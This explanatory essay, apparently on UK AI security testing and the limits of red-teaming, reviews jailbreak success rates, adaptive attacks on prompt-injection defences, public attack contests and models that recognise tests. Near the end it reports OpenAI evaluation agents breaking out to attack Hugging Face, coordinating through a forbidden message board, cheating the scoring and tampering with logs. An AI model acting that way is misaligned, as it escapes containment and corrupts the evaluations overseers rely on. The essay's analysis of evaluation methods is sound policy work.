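In results OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The figures appear to exclude the separate programs OpenAI uses to look for misuse, so attacks on the finished product may succeed less often. In the model's system card, OpenAI describes testing by its own staff and outsiders, new rounds of automated red teaming, and checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked.

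Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, so there is no pre-release AISI result for comparison.

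AISI did test the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests, and AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 91.5% safety figure for Astra. AISI's experts were looking for any method that worked, whereas OpenAI's figure is an average over a set of attempts, so a model could score well on it and still be vulnerable to one good jailbreak.

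AISI also measures how long its experts take to break a model. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

This is real progress, but only for the best-protected models and certain kinds of malicious request. Safeguards on other models were weaker, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A few hours' work would not deter a determined attacker, and automation may reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

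### Voluntary access and the promised law

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and in September 2026 its access became less certain. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

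The US government reversed its request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Even in that short time, a company could have released a model without AISI testing it, and AISI could have done nothing about it.

In January 2025, in the document that introduced the final Code, the UK government committed to binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models and to putting AISI on a statutory footing. Nearly two years later, there was still no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. The committee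 also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The promised law might not close these gaps. It could make AISI a permanent statutory body without giving it the right to test anything, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He offered AI companies AISI's help with evaluations but did not announce a law requiring them to accept it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but that covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Another £500 million is available for purposes including testing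 frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools and hospitals.

The US government has intervened more forcefully. It shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers. The Straits Times reports that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. These reports come after an incident, so they cannot replace testing before release.

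## How much does a passed security test show?

DSIT drafted the Code when research on AI security was, in the words of the UK government's 2024 consultation paper, "still nascent". The government dated the field back only about five years. Queen's University Belfast had analysed 415 sources on the subject, most of them from academics and only 28% from industry. Few real attacks were on record, so there was also no good way to check whether systems that did well in tests were safer in use.

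People also used the term "red teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha examined six exercises, mostly run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, while in others paid members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers short of time tended to repeat attacks that worked easily and leave harder ones untried. Only half the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and Sinha warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". But all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

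Since then, researchers have run much larger tests, attacked published defences again with better methods, and studied what an attack success rate measures. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, published in 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still describes red teaming as an important tool.

### What failed attacks can show

Suppose testers attack a system 300 times and fail every time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3/n after n attempts with no successes.

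If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table shows how many failed attempts are needed to support a claim that the success rate is below 1%.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
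| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures assume that attacks after release will be like those in the test, and that each attempt is independent. Real attackers study why an attempt failed, adjust their approach and share what works. Once they find a working attack they can reuse it, so the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. The 63% can also be too high. If the 1% average comes from one weak feature in a hundred, an attacker who never tries that feature will fail every time.

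### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence it targets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the most promising attack for each defence and adjusted it as they went.

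"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they target, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence had let through only 2% of attacks in a standard test, but 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. A filter called PIGuard did better, though 71% still got through. The paper also reports a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of problems, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together solved every problem.

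The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An ordinary criminal might therefore succeed less often. The results are still strong evidence against trusting a near-zero score from a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Testing is still useful on this view, because each successful attack shows the developer a real weakness. The filters also stop some unsophisticated attackers.

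Adaptive attacks sometimes make a smaller difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of the same defences on two small models. On one, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. How far a score falls depends partly on how good the new attack is.

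An adaptive attack may also fail because it is not working properly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes a test using a published program that improves its attacks by learning from partial successes. In most set-ups the program had no partial successes to learn from, so the paper does not count these results as evidence that the defence is robust. A company eager to launch a product might have reported only that no attacks succeeded.

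*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check the model's replies before users saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is better evidence than most passed tests offer, because the attacker adapted and the check did not depend on the model's judgement. But it covers only leaked secrets, and a check on replies would not stop an assistant from deleting a file.

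### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, AISI and the AI security company Gray Swan held a public contest to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or databases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested. Indirect prompt injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The Code covers some of the attackers' goals, such as getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records, but not others, such as getting it to write a scam.

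The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. When they tried one attack per behaviour, it succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, at least one succeeded for nearly every behaviour on most models. An attacker who starts with proven attacks can therefore have a much higher success rate than the average attempt in a contest would suggest.

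Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a follow-up with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, attackers had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 61% chance of seeing them all fail, and might conclude that the model was secure.

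Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. But Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as measures of security in real use. Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They also spread their efforts unevenly across models and scenarios.

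By autumn 2026, the best models had become much harder to break with attacks from these contests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Repeated testing probably helped, since the organisers gave developers the successful attacks on their own models. AISI found that the best-protected models take longer to jailbreak, which also suggests that testing and fixing can increase the effort an attack requires.

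Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then checked whether the problem was nearly solved. They had groups of AI agents share notes while attacking models in 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the model use a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which every attack failed.

| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
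|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attacker. The rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 3% of scenarios. That calculation is sound, but it applies only to the weaker attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of attempts and in 34% with more.

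The researchers switched off the protections Google adds outside the Gemini models, so a finished product might resist attacks better. A model might also resist a plainly malicious instruction more firmly than a harmless but irrelevant one. Still, the experiment suggests that a passed test becomes less informative over time, because attackers can use better AI models as they come out while the tested system stays the same.

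### Comparing attack success rates

Two tests can produce very different percentages for equally secure systems if they count successes differently. In the 2025 agent contest, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the average success rate per user session was 12.7%. A buyer who compared one product's rate per attempt with another's rate per session would be misled.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They cite a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study's method collected 392 answers to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the rival had a single answer. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting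 at least one harmful answer among 392 would be 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment on two older Llama models, sending each request 49 times. On most settings, about 20% of individual answers counted as successful attacks. When they made the answers more random, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose considerably, even where the average success rate barely changed. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over many attempts. In a further test on one of the models, repeating each request 50 times worked for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study worked for 88% on that model, although the two studies judged success somewhat differently. A test that sends each request once can therefore miss much of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

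Another source of error is the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

T is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attackers really succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If T is 90% and F is 30% for the first system, its measured rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the second, its measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

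Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misread one Claude model's safe answers as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend checking a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each type of attack. In a security test, a low T is more dangerous than these false alarms, because a judge that misses successful attacks can turn a failure into a pass.

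### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The leading commercial models did much better than chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

There is also some evidence that models notice tests in the middle of a task, without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for looking inside it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models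 very rarely mentioned being tested, but notes that they may sometimes realise it without saying so.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. When Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little or no effect on open models' answers, and earlier work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

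Much of this evidence concerns models that misbehave on their own initiative, which is mostly a separate issue from the attacks the Code covers. But a model that suspected it was being tested might also become warier of the documents it was reading, and so resist more prompt injection attacks in the test than in an office. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that models can recognise tests. Hidden backdoors are a clearer case of a model behaving well in tests and badly later.

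### When a test does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days through a message board they were not supposed to have.

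OpenAI put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, concerned attacks by AI, so it was not the kind of test the Code asks for. But organisations that test agents for weaknesses need to contain them too. If testers connect an assistant to a real email account to see whether it leaks data, a successful attack could leak real data. The harmful cyber test that AISI disclosed in 2026 suggests the problem is not confined to one company. The draft Code required Developers to keep separate environments for research and live models, but the July incident shows agents can sometimes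 get around such barriers.

The incident also casts doubt on test scores. An agent that cheats can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In a security test, an agent with access to the scoring system could hide a successful attack. Testers therefore have to protect the scoring and logs from the system they are testing.

### Work on shared methods

DSIT removed red teaming from the Code partly because there was no agreed international framework for it. Gray Swan's contests have since become close to a shared test. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several leading AI companies take part in the work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and current models in each round, so that developers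 could not do well just by training on old attacks.

They have also published the software for running the tests, but not most of the successful attacks. Publishing the attacks would help criminals and make the test easier to game, but withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the strongest tests. Kurakin and colleagues found only one openly available adaptive attacker that they could run for comparison. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios on an older Gemini model with its external protections turned on, while their own method broke 6. A small company that relied on the public tool could pass its own test mainly because the tool was weak.

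A shared contest is also narrower than a standard for security assessments. It covers agents and prompt injection, but not poisoned training data or fraud detectors, and it sets no pass mark. Feffer and Sinha proposed a list of questions for any red-teaming exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether testers' resources match those of a real attacker, and who will see the report. An organisation can answer these questions before testing begins, so that it does not set the pass mark after seeing the results.
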